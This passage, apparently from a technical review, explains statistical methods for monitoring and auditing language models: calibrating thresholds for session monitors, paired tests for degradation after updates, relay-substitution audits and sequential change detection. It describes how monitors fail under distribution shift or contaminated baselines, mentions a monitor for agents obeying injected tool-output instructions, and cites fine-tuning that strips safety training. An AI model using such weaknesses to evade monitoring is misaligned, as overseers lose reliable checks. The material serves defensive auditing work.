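The added 1/(n + 1) treats the next session as a false alarm. In a constructed example with 200 safe sessions and a 5% target, (k + 1)/201 must be at most 0.05, so at most k = 9 false alarms are acceptable. The tester sorts the 200 sessions by their lowest score and sets λ at the tenth of these scores, counting from the bottom, which leaves nine sessions below it.

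If we only need to know whether a session was flagged, this is the same as flagging every session with a conformal p-value of 5% or less, so it has the same weakness. In the example, the false positive rate averages just under 5% but exceeds 5% for about 45% of baselines.

The *upper-confidence-bound* procedure guards against a baseline sample that is unrepresentative by chance. For each λ, the tester calculates an upper limit on the true false positive rate with, say, 95% confidence, then chooses the highest λ whose limit is within the target. If the target is 5% and the baseline has 200 safe sessions, an exact binomial limit allows at most 4 false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues use a slightly more cautious limit, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which would allow 3.

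| Safe sessions in the baseline | False alarms allowed, conformal risk control | False alarms allowed, upper confidence bound | Average false positive rate with the upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2 | 0 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 200 | 9 | 4 | 2.5% |
| 500 | 24 | 16 | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 49 | 38 | 3.9% |

*Constructed example: 5% target, 95% confidence, exact binomial limits, no ties.*

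With a small baseline, a threshold that meets the stronger guarantee has a false positive rate less than half of what is permitted, so it detects fewer anomalies than a threshold that uses the full allowance. The gap between the actual and permitted rates narrows as the baseline grows. An operator who will use one threshold for months has good reason to accept this loss of power and use the upper confidence bound.

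Both procedures can control the miss rate instead. The tester then needs labelled unsafe sessions and chooses the lowest λ that keeps the miss rate within the target. This leaves the false positive rate uncontrolled, and it was high in Schirmer and colleagues' experiments when they set a low miss rate. The guarantee covers only unsafe sessions like the labelled ones, so it offers little assurance about a new kind of anomaly.

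### How the procedures performed

Schirmer and colleagues first tested the monitors on mathematical reasoning, counting a wrong final answer as unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 26%. The verifier was a model trained to judge individual steps of a solution.

They compared the two threshold procedures with two versions of a sequential test from *E-valuator* (2025). A sequential test accumulates evidence over the steps, so several mildly suspicious steps can together trigger an alarm. E-valuator estimates how many times more probable the scores so far are in failed sessions than in successful ones. The "anytime" version compares this ratio with a fixed cut-off, and the "PAC" version sets the cut-off from further successful sessions.

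Both threshold procedures and the PAC version kept the false positive rate within their guarantees for both models. The anytime version exceeded its 5% and 10% targets on Mistral's answers, possibly because its guarantee assumes that the ratio is exact, whereas in practice classifiers estimate it from data.

The anytime version had the highest power at low targets, but its excess false positives make that comparison unfair. The PAC version and the upper confidence bound had similar power, and conformal risk control had more power than the upper confidence bound, as expected from its looser threshold. The simple thresholds raised correct alarms after about half of the steps, much earlier than the sequential tests. The delay measure covers only the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches late-developing failures will appear slower. Part of the difference may therefore reflect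 which failures the monitors caught.

The other experiments used harmful conversations. In Anthropic's Red Teaming data, people tried over several turns to get harmful answers from a model, and the verifier was Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier. The FineHarm data contain single exchanges, and the verifier was a small model trained on the same data set to spot harm token by token. All the monitors controlled false positives on both data sets.

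Power depended much more on the verifier than on the statistical method. Power was close to 100% on FineHarm and stayed below 80% on Red Teaming. The PAC version had the highest power on Red Teaming, and the two threshold procedures had the highest on FineHarm. The data sets differ in more than their verifiers, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the verifier's effect.

In a further experiment on Mistral's mathematics answers, Schirmer and colleagues kept the same monitors but replaced the verifier's scores with a signal that takes almost no extra compute, the lowest log probability Mistral gave to any token in a step. With a false positive target of about 30%, power fell from over 90% to around 50%. A correctly set threshold limits false alarms but cannot make up for information missing from the scores. Few operators could tolerate false alarms in 30% of normal sessions, so this signal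 would be of little use here.

### What breaks the guarantee

All of these guarantees fail if the new traffic differs from the baseline. In one experiment, Gao tested a monitor designed to detect agents that obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. He used 100 normal cases to set a threshold that gave 95% confidence that the false positive rate was at most 10%. On new tasks, the monitor flagged 14 of 75 normal cases (18.7%). Gao calculates that a result at least this bad would occur about 0.2% of the time if both sets came from the same distribution, so an unlucky baseline probably doesn't explain it.

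Li reports a more extreme failure. His classifiers assign each piece of network traffic a set of plausible labels, and conformal calibration is meant to limit how often the set omits the correct label. When he applied classifiers to traffic from another data set, the sets omitted the correct label every time in all 12 combinations tested, even where the classifier's single best guess was right 78% of the time. Nearly all the sets were empty because no label looked normal enough. An operator could notice the empty sets without knowing the correct labels.

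Recalibrating the threshold on recent traffic helps if someone can label enough of it. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) studies checks on agents' tool calls. In one experiment, the error rate under a fixed threshold rose from 1.7% to 5.7% as the detector became noisier, while regular recalibration kept errors stable. According to the paper, a guarantee obtained on one set of tools does not extend to another.

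Unnoticed anomalies in the baseline usually make the test flag too few cases, because they tend to have high scores, which raise the p-values of new cases. In Bashari and colleagues' image experiments, a baseline with 5% anomalies reduced the false positive rate from the intended 1% to 0.4%. A clean baseline would have given about twice the power.

Contamination can also increase false positives slightly if the scorer rates the anomalies as more normal than the normal cases. For a baseline of 950 normal cases and 50 anomalies, Bashari and colleagues' formula implies that a test set to a 5% false positive rate has an actual rate of at most about 5.3%.

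Deleting the highest-scoring baseline cases without checking them is more harmful, because some of them are normal. When Bashari and colleagues deleted the top 5% of the same contaminated baselines, the false positive rate rose to 3.6%, above the 1% target. They recommend labelling the most suspicious cases and removing only confirmed anomalies. With 50 labels, this kept the false positive rate at 0.8% and recovered most of the lost power.

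The guarantee also fails if a tester adjusts the threshold on the same data used to report its performance. For example, a tester might run a monitor on 50 normal sessions, set the threshold just above the highest score, and report a false positive rate of zero. The expected rate on new sessions is about 2%, and the 95% upper limit is 5.8%. Gao avoided this problem by fixing the scorer and threshold before looking at the test data and using those data only once. A tester who tries several scorers and keeps the one that looks best also needs to test it on data not used to choose it.

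## Testing whether a model has changed

To find out whether an update has made a model worse, a tester gives the old and new versions the same questions and compares the results. The choice of statistical test depends on whether the answers have right-or-wrong scores.

### Paired tests for right-or-wrong scores

In this constructed example, both versions of a model answer the same 10,000 questions:

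| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 4,510 | 490 (b) |
| Old version wrong | 410 (c) | 4,590 |

Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 49.2%. The two versions got the same result on 9,100 questions, so only the other 900 help determine which version is better. Those 900 consist of b = 490 losses (the old version was right and the new one wrong) and c = 410 gains (the reverse).

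If the versions are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to be a loss as a gain. The number of losses then follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and a probability of 1/2. The p-value of the *exact one-sided McNemar test* is the probability of at least b losses:

p = [C(b+c, b) + C(b+c, b+1) + … + C(b+c, b+c)] / 2^(b+c).

Here it is about 0.004, so the tester raises a flag.

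A tester who treated the two accuracies as independent would get a p-value of about 0.13 and raise no flag. Ignoring the pairing gives a standard error of 0.71 percentage points for the difference, whereas the paired standard error, √(b + c)/N for N questions, is 0.30 points. At a 5% threshold, the independent test would detect a real drop of 0.8 points about 11% of the time, compared with about 85% for the paired test.

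Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, give an approximate formula for the paired test's power at a 5% threshold:

power ≈ Φ(δ√(N/f) − 1.645).

Here δ is the true drop in accuracy, f is the flip rate (the share of questions on which the versions' scores differ), and Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. A tester therefore needs an estimate of the flip rate to choose a sample size. Detecting a drop of 0.2 percentage points with 95% power takes about 81,000 questions if 3% of scores flip and about 244,000 if 9% do.

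The test assumes that the questions are independent, so the p-value is too small when they are clustered. Kübler and colleagues point out that a tester could make the p-value as small as they like by rerunning a benchmark at temperature 0 and counting every run as new data.

Their solution is to average each question's scores over the runs and use a *permutation test*. The tester calculates the difference between the two versions on each question, then randomly reverses the sign of each difference, many times over. If the versions are equally good, swapping their scores on a question should make no systematic difference. The p-value is

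p = (1 + number of shuffles with an average drop at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

This has the same form as the conformal p-value, so the number of shuffles limits how small it can be.

The permutation test also handles scores that are not just right or wrong. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, Kübler and colleagues scored answers by their overlap with correct ones. For a version of Llama-3.1 8B compressed to 4-bit weights, the test gave a p-value of 0.00001. Converting the scores to right or wrong first raised the p-value to 0.042, because it discarded the size of each difference.

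### Reruns and compressed models

Kübler and colleagues tested how much rounding differences affect benchmark scores at temperature 0 by running Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. They compared this run with four others: a repeat, one with different serving software, one on a single graphics processor instead of eight, and one on another type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores flipped, but losses and gains nearly balanced, and none of their tests flagged any of the four setups. Four setups are far too few to confirm a 5% false positive rate, though the rate also stayed at about 5% or below in their simulations.

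They then tested compressed versions. One saved memory by storing the model's attention cache, its working record of the text so far, in 8-bit numbers. It had 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains, a drop of 0.79 points, and the McNemar test on all the questions gave a p-value of 0.00002. Two benchmarks, in mathematics and professional knowledge, accounted for 187 of the 199 net losses.

Counting flips alone would not have distinguished this version from another with 8-bit weights and activations. That version had almost the same flip rate (8.7% against 9.0%) but showed no sign of being worse, with 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains. A rule of thumb from earlier work treats a flip rate of 5% as a warning and would flag both versions. Another ignores accuracy drops of up to 2 points and would flag neither.

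The smallest drop that Kübler and colleagues report detecting is 0.3 points, for Llama-3.3 70B with the same 8-bit cache. They excluded the mathematics benchmark because a parsing problem gave even the original model scores near zero. The remaining 20,282 questions had 453 losses and 395 gains. The evidence for this drop is modest, although they describe such drops as confidently attributable to real degradation. Three ways of combining the benchmarks gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076, and a Bonferroni correction for trying all three would raise the smallest to 0.075. The power formula implies that a test on all the questions together would detect a real drop of 0.3 points in this model about two-thirds of the time.

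The tests also flagged all three 4-bit versions, including a 70B one whose collapse in accuracy pointed to a fault in the serving software.

### Combining several benchmarks

A compressed model may lose a little accuracy everywhere or a lot on one kind of task. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine benchmarks into one p-value:

- The *pooled test* adds up the losses and gains from all benchmarks and applies the McNemar test to the totals. Large benchmarks therefore count for more.
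- The *largest-drop test* divides each benchmark's excess of losses by its standard error and takes the highest result. To get the p-value, the tester simulates how high this maximum would be if every flip were a coin toss.
- *Fisher's method*, mentioned earlier for batches of cases, here combines one p-value from each benchmark. If the benchmarks are independent and the model is no worse, its test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per benchmark.

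In simulations with up to 20 tasks and a flip rate of 10%, the pooled test had the most power when every task got worse by 0.4 points. The largest-drop test had the most power when a single task got worse by 1.6 points, since the other tasks only added noise to the pooled totals. Fisher's method had power between the other two in both cases.

In the experiments with real models, a version counted as degraded if any of the three p-values was below 5%. That rule's false positive rate could be as high as 15%, though it was lower in the simulations. A tester who wants to keep the rate at 5% can choose one method in advance, based on the kind of damage they expect, or use a threshold of 1.7% for each p-value.

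Questions that never flip cost money to run and add nothing to the test. Kübler and colleagues ran the original 8B model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and removed those whose scores never changed. This cut the benchmark almost in half and kept 86 to 89% of the flips in two compressed versions of the model. The shortened benchmark can miss some changes, however, because an altered model may fail on the removed questions that the original always got right.

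### Comparing the text itself

Accuracy tests require questions with known answers, and they miss changes that leave the score the same, such as a new tendency to recommend one company's products. To detect those changes, the tester has to compare the model's earlier and later answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a *kernel two-sample test*. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two answers are. Their main one counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The test statistic, the *maximum mean discrepancy*, compares similarity within and between the two samples:

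MMD = (average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

In a constructed example with one-word answers, the old model says "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, while the new model says each 50% of the time. Two answers from the old model match with probability 0.58, two from the new model with probability 0.50, and one from each with probability 0.50. The discrepancy is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. The discrepancy would be zero if the models were identical.

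Real samples almost never give exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large a discrepancy to expect by chance. A tester with plenty of answers from the reference model can repeatedly draw two samples from them and recalculate the statistic. Otherwise, they can use a permutation test, which shuffles the answers between the two samples. This works because the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary if the same model wrote all the answers. When each prompt has a fixed number of answers in both samples, the shuffling should stay within prompts so that differences between prompts do not distort the result.

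Gao and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia paragraph. With about 10 answers per prompt and a 5% false positive rate, the median power was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies generated text). Power was much lower against 16-bit versions of the 32-bit originals. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts were not.

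The kernel affects the test's power because it determines which differences count. A kernel that only matches identical answers can in theory detect any change, but it needs far more data because two 50-token answers are rarely identical. Counting matching tokens works better with small samples but misses some kinds of change. For an AI agent, the tester can compare actions instead of text. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to an agent's choice of tools, where it reduces to the squared distance between the two sets of choice frequencies.

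In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues ran their test on 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models and flagged 11. Some endpoints were further from the published model than an entirely different model would have been. If all 31 had served the published models faithfully, a test with a 5% false positive rate would have flagged one or two on average, so most of the 11 flags probably reflect real differences.

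A tester with a local copy of the model can use a *rank-based uniformity test*. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the tester takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from the local copy, then ranks the API's answer among them using the copy's token probabilities. If the API runs the same model as the local copy, every rank is equally likely. The test needs few API requests but a lot of local computation.

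### Tests that need only a few tokens

Running a kernel test every hour is expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reduces the cost by using prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token of the answer. At temperature 0, a model normally returns the same first token every time, and a small change to its parameters has no visible effect. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can make the model return one of them every time.

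To find these *border inputs*, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce different answers. Exact ties should be almost impossible in theory, but rounding and small variations in hardware calculations make them common. The search found border inputs on 73 to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how many prompts it tried and whether it included models that had to reason before answering.

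The simplest version of the test flags a change if a token appears in one sample and not in the other. If two tokens are equally likely, three new answers to one prompt will all be the same 25% of the time, so the test would wrongly flag an unchanged model 25% of the time. Six answers reduce this false positive rate to about 3%, provided the original sample is large. The monitor in the paper instead takes three answers to each of five prompts, measures how far the token frequencies have moved from a 50-answer baseline, and averages over the prompts.

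The paper tested this monitor on nine small models altered by fine-tuning, pruning (removal of parameters) or random noise. It reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. A useless test has an area of 0.5. The monitor reached 0.90, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The kernel test reached 0.61 at similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. These figures combine all thresholds, so they do not give the false positive rate or power at any particular one.

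Over 23 days of daily checks on 53 commercial endpoints, the monitor found eight lasting changes. The provider's public change log confirms one, in which the provider redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The other seven lack direct confirmation. In the laboratory tests, the method still scored 0.87 when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning. It is sensitive enough that a change of graphics processor or serving software could also raise a flag.

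### Auditing resellers

Relays resell access to many companies' models through one interface, and a dishonest relay could substitute a cheaper model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for substitution that uses five prompts, each asking the model to choose from a short list, such as numbers or colours. Models have stable and distinctive preferences in such choices. The auditor first collects 1,000 answers per prompt from a trusted endpoint, usually the developer's own, as a reference. Each audit then needs 50 answers per prompt from the relay, or 250 in total.

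For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares the relay's choices with the reference. It adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over all the possible choices, where the expected counts assume that both endpoints have the same preferences. The *Cauchy combination test* then merges the five p-values:

T = average of tan[π(0.5 − pⱼ)], and combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π.

Very small p-values dominate the average. In a constructed example with p-values of 0.001, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the combined p-value is about 0.005, so one revealing prompt is enough to trigger a flag. The formula is still approximately valid when the p-values are correlated, as they may be if the relay sends several requests to the same server.

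Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. For each of four models, they report that more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, averaged across one honest relay and 15 substitutes. Since the honest relay makes up a sixteenth of that average, the false positive rate could be as high as 8%. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and collecting the reference answers between $0.06 and $0.96.

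The test is much less reliable as evidence of fraud, because a relay can alter the answers without changing the model. Miao and colleagues applied 26 changes of settings or system prompt to the four models and ran 100 audits of each combination. After minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, the test flagged up to 31% of audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5. After instructions about style or format, such as answering in lowercase, it flagged at least 99% of audits of DeepSeek Flash. An auditor who regards such changes as legitimate needs a null hypothesis that includes them, as in API-TAIL.

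If the auditor has reference answers from possible substitutes, they can also look for the model, or mixture of models, that best explains the relay's answers. In simulations where every request went to a substitute, this method identified it 98% of the time with five answers per prompt. When half of the requests went to a substitute, the estimated share was typically off by about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt. The true substitute was always among the auditor's candidates, which a real auditor cannot guarantee.

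*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses similar prompts but compares the seller's answers with token probabilities from the developer's API. It sends each of 12 prompts 50 times and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q log(q/p), where p is the official probability of each answer and q is the seller's. It then corrects the results for sampling noise and averages them. If the official model chose each of two digits half the time and the seller's chose one of them 74% of the time, the divergence would be about 0.12.

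An audit covered six third-party services offering DeepSeek V4 Flash, with DeepSeek's own service as a control. The control scored almost exactly zero, with a p-value of 0.515. All six third-party services scored between 0.12 and 0.57, with p-values of 0.00035 after correction for multiple tests. DeepInfra, one of the six, states that it serves an 8-bit version, so flagging it does not indicate deception. The p-values assume that repeated requests are independent and that the official probabilities are exact, and they will be too small if either assumption fails.

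| Test | What the tester needs | Answers from the tested model | False positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact McNemar | Right-or-wrong scores for both versions on the same questions | 25,282 in the 8B experiments | At most 5% by design | About 48% for a 0.3-point drop with 9% flips |
| Kernel test | Text from both models | About 250 | 5%, set by simulation | Median 77.4% against compression and watermarks |
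| Border inputs | Text at temperature 0, before and after | 15 single tokens per check, after a baseline of 250 | Depends on the threshold | Area under the ROC curve 0.90 |
| Relay audit with five prompts | Text from the relay and a trusted endpoint | 250 | Nominally 5%; below 8% for four models | Above 99% on average against full substitution, for the same four |
| Ventor-QTest, average divergence | Text from the seller, token probabilities from the developer | 600 single tokens | Nominally 5% across all the services together | About 90%, by calculation, for a divergence of 0.03 |

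*The power figures refer to different kinds of change, so they do not rank the tests. The McNemar power is calculated from the formula above.*

### Detectable and important changes

None of the tests on text measures whether the new answers are worse. Wu and colleagues checked this by running two benchmarks on the same seven services. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy ranged from 69.7 to 74.7% and had little relation to the audit results, so the flagged services showed no clear loss. But a moderate correlation could easily have gone unnoticed, because the standard error of each accuracy is about 3 points and, with only seven services, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level.

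Terminal-Bench gives an agent 89 tasks to complete through the command line. The average divergence did not predict success here either. Aliyun had by far the largest divergence, 0.57, and completed 50.6% of the tasks, close to the official service's 53.9%. Ark, which was also flagged, completed 59.6%. DigitalOcean had one of the smallest divergences, 0.125, but completed the fewest tasks, 37.1%.

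DigitalOcean did stand out on the audit's second measure, which detects occasional large deviations. Wu and colleagues had each service write 20 sequences of 500 tokens and calculated how far each sequence's average surprisal was from the value expected under the official model. DigitalOcean's largest deviation was 0.060, compared with 0.035 for the official service. Wu and colleagues suggest that rare large deviations may do more harm in long tasks, where one bad step can ruin all the later ones.

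The benchmark results fit this explanation only partly. DigitalOcean completed 82.6% of the shortest tasks and 13.6% of the longest, but the average for five other services also fell, from 76.5% to 28.2%. DigitalOcean was 6 percentage points above that average on the shortest quarter of tasks, then 31, 19 and 15 points below it on the second, third and longest quarters, so the gap did not grow steadily with task length. Of its 56 failures, 47 were timeouts, which a slow server could cause without any change to the model. The audit and the benchmark also took place at different times.

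A direct check would run both services on the same tasks at the same time, cap steps instead of minutes, and apply the paired McNemar test to the results. It would need more tasks than Terminal-Bench has. With its 89 tasks and a flip rate of 20%, the test reaches 80% power only for a drop of about 12 percentage points or more.

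## Watching a model over time

A provider can change a model at any time, so anyone who relies on it has to keep testing it. Each new test is another chance to flag a normal model by mistake, just as each step of an agent's session is another chance for a false alarm.

### Repeated looks

If a tester checks a normal model every hour, using fresh answers and a test with a 1% false positive rate, the test will raise a false alarm about once every four days on average. The 500-prompt refusal test has a false positive rate of 4.7%, so a tester who runs it daily for 30 days has a 76% chance of flagging a normal model at least once.

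Testers can run into the same problem with a single experiment if they keep adding data and recalculating the p-value. Medical researchers do this when they check a clinical trial before it ends. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how much it raises the false positive rate, and how strict each look has to be to bring the total back to 5%:

| Number of looks | False positive rate with a 5% threshold at each look | Threshold per look for a 5% total |
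|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | not given |

*Two-sided tests at equal intervals on normally distributed data.*

Five looks at the accumulating data give a false positive rate of 14%, compared with 23% for five tests on separate data. The rate is lower because each look includes the data from earlier ones, so the results tend to agree. It still approaches 100% as the number of looks grows.

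In one of Pocock's examples, researchers compared two drug combinations for lymphoma and analysed the results five times. At the last analysis, the p-value was below 0.05 but above 0.0158, the cutoff for each of five analyses at an overall 5% level, so the result did not count as significant.

Pocock's correction requires the tester to fix the number of looks at the data in advance, so it suits an audit with an end date but not a model that may stay in service indefinitely.

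### Average run length and the CUSUM chart

Most alarm rules will eventually flag a normal model if monitoring never ends, but the tester can control how often this happens. The usual measure is the *average run length*, the expected number of observations before an alarm. SAS, a maker of statistical software, advises choosing a chart's settings so that this average is high while the process is on target and low after a shift.

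For independent tests, the average run length on a normal model is one divided by the false positive rate, but a false alarm can come much sooner. An hourly test with a 1% false positive rate has an average run length of 100 hours but a 21% chance of a false alarm on the first day.

Testing each day's data separately also wastes information, because several slightly high days in a row never add up to a flag. The *CUSUM chart* (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced for factory inspection in 1954, adds them up. To detect a rise, the tester starts with a sum of zero and updates it after each observation:

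Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k).

Here xₜ is the new observation and k is a reference value between the normal average and the raised one. An observation above k increases the sum, and one below k reduces it, but never below zero. The tester raises a flag when the sum exceeds a limit h, which JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* calls the decision interval.

Suppose a tester sends 100 harmless prompts a day to a model that normally refuses 2% of them, and wants to detect a rise to 4%. The tester sets k at 3 and h at 5. Each day, they add that day's refusals to a running sum and subtract k, resetting the sum to 0 if it falls below 0. They raise a flag when the sum exceeds h. If the model refuses 2, 5, 4, 3, 5 and 5 prompts over six days, the sums are 0, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 7, so the tester raises a flag on the sixth day.

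With these settings, the average run length, or time to a false alarm, is about 460 days if the refusal rate stays at 2%. If the rate rises to 4% when the sum is zero, the flag comes after 6.2 days on average. A rule that flags any day with seven or more refusals is worse on both measures. On average, it raises a false alarm every 246 days and takes 9.4 days to flag the same rise.

Without the minimum of zero, months of normal behaviour would build up a large negative sum, and a real rise would have to cancel it before the chart could signal.

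The average run length is very sensitive to errors in the estimated normal rate. If the model has always refused 2.5% of these prompts, the same chart raises a false alarm every 66 days on average instead of every 460. A tester who estimates the rate from a small baseline sample could easily make an error that large.

### Testing by betting

A newer approach, *testing by betting*, can limit the chance of ever flagging a normal model, however long the monitoring lasts. The tester imagines a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on every observation against the null hypothesis that the model is normal. The bets are fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it. To limit the false positive rate to α, the tester flags the model when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a rate of 5%.

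Take a bet on a refusal rate of 4% against the normal 2%. Each answer multiplies the wealth by its likelihood ratio:

- A refusal multiplies it by 0.04/0.02 = 2.
- Any other answer multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98.

If the model is normal, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. The wealth is therefore an *e-value*, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

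*Ville's inequality* provides the guarantee. If the null hypothesis is true,

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. No stopping rule can turn fair bets into an expected profit, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. If the gambler reaches 20 with probability q, the expected final wealth is at least 20q, so q is at most 1/20.

The inequality covers every moment at once, so the tester may check the result after each answer, stop early, or continue past the planned end because it looks promising. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary batch tests, which are valid only at sample sizes fixed in advance.

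Being able to check the betting test after every prompt makes it less sensitive than the fixed test. After 500 prompts, 16 refusals are enough for a flag in the fixed test, but they leave the gambler with a wealth of only about 3. The betting test requires a wealth of 20, and at that point it takes 19 refusals to get there, since 18 give 12.7 and 19 give 25.8. If the refusal rate is 4%, the fixed test detects the rise 85% of the time. The betting test detects it by the 500th prompt at least 62% of the time, not counting the cases in which the wealth reached 20 earlier and then fell back.

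In return, the betting test can stop early or keep running. At a refusal rate of 4%, it will eventually raise a flag, and it needs about 380 to 465 prompts on average to do so.

### Choosing the bet

A badly chosen bet can leave the test with little power, though it does not increase false positives. In the constructed example, detecting a rise to 3% takes at least 3,770 prompts on average if the gambler bets on 4%, compared with about 1,350 to 1,540 if the gambler bets on 3%. If the rate rises only to 2.8%, the gambler who bets on 4% loses money on average and may never detect the change.

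The tester can spread the initial wealth over several bets or change the bet as results come in. Both are valid as long as the tester chooses each bet before seeing the answer it applies to. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses likelihood-ratio bets like the one above and a version that estimates the alternative from earlier answers.

Labelling costs can influence the design too. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026), a cheap predictor estimates the score of every prompt in a pool, and the tester pays for true labels on a random selection. Each label gives an estimate of the pool's true average:

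Z = μ + (Y − m(X)) / r(X).

Here μ is the average prediction, Y is the true label, m(X) is the prediction for prompt X, and r(X) is that prompt's chance of selection relative to uniform sampling. Dividing by r(X) keeps the prompts selected more often from biasing the result. The tester can therefore concentrate on prompts where the predictor is unreliable, and bet on the resulting estimates.

The null hypothesis still has to be right. If the normal refusal rate is 2.5% but the tester assumes 2%, the bet on 4% has a 22 to 30% chance of eventually flagging the unchanged model, instead of at most 5%.

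### Changes that come late

A single gambler works well for testing whether a model already differs from its baseline. A later change is harder to detect because the gambler will have lost nearly everything by then. In the example, after 30 normal days with 100 prompts each, the gambler typically has about five billionths of the starting wealth. If the refusal rate then rises to 4%, flagging the change takes about four weeks, compared with four or five days if the rate had been 4% from the start.

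The solution is to start a new gambler, with a wealth of 1, at every observation. The CUSUM approach follows the richest gambler. The *Shiryaev–Roberts* procedure adds up the wealth of all of them, which takes only one line of arithmetic:

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) × (multiplier for observation t), starting from M₀ = 0.

*E-detectors* (2022) extends this idea to cases where the tester cannot specify the full distribution of normal behaviour. Flagging when the total reaches 1/α guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α. This holds because one gambler joins at each observation with a stake of 1 and the bets are fair, so the expected total at the moment of the flag cannot exceed the expected number of observations.

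A threshold of 20 on the gamblers' total wealth guarantees an average of only 20 prompts between false alarms, whereas a single gambler with the same threshold has at most a 5% chance of ever raising one. To guarantee an average of a year between false alarms at 100 prompts a day, the tester has to set the threshold at 36,500. Detecting a rise to 4% then takes at most 14 days on average, and usually less, because the earlier gamblers' wealth also counts towards the total.

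A tester could limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this often means a longer delay in detecting a change. The limit makes sense if a single false alarm would have serious consequences, such as the operator withdrawing the model.

### A betting test for changes in behaviour

A refusal is easy to count, but many behaviours have scores on a continuous scale. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, which Richter and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, applies betting to such scores. The tester sends each prompt to the original model and the current one, and a scorer gives each answer a *behaviour score* between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity. A small neural network φ learns from earlier answers how to tell the two models' scores apart. For each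 new pair of scores, b from the original model and b′ from the current one, the wealth is multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).

Here ε is the tolerance. For example, if φ gives the two scores 0.2 and −0.1, the wealth is multiplied by 1.3 and then divided by exp(ε).

The null hypothesis is that no network of the permitted kind can separate the models' scores by more than ε on average. The expected multiplier is then at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1, so Ville's inequality applies and the tester can flag a change whenever the wealth reaches 20.

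Richter and colleagues tested Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, three open-weight models that were current in 2024 and had 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one to remove its safety training and saved ten versions along the way. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the least-changed versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of 48 runs. It needed fewer samples to detect versions that had changed more.

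To measure false positives, the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The rates stayed below 5%, but 24 runs per model is weak evidence. In one set of runs, the test flagged Llama 3 once (4.2%) and never flagged the other two models. One flag in 24 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 21%, so the assurance of a 5% limit comes from the mathematics of the test rather than from these runs.

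The same runs included a standard two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, repeated after every batch of 25 samples. It flagged two of the three unchanged models in 8.3% of runs each and the third in none. Those four false alarms in 72 runs are far fewer than Pocock's figures would suggest for 160 repeated tests, though Richter and colleagues treat them as the result of repeated testing inflating the error rate. One possible reason for the low count is that both samples came from the same prompts, which makes their scores more alike than those of the independent samples the test is designed for.

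Noise in the scorer slowed detection but did not lower the final detection rate. The tolerance is harder to choose because it refers to a distance that depends on the network and the amount of training data. For two of the altered versions, the estimated distance from Llama 3 was still rising after the network had used the whole data set.

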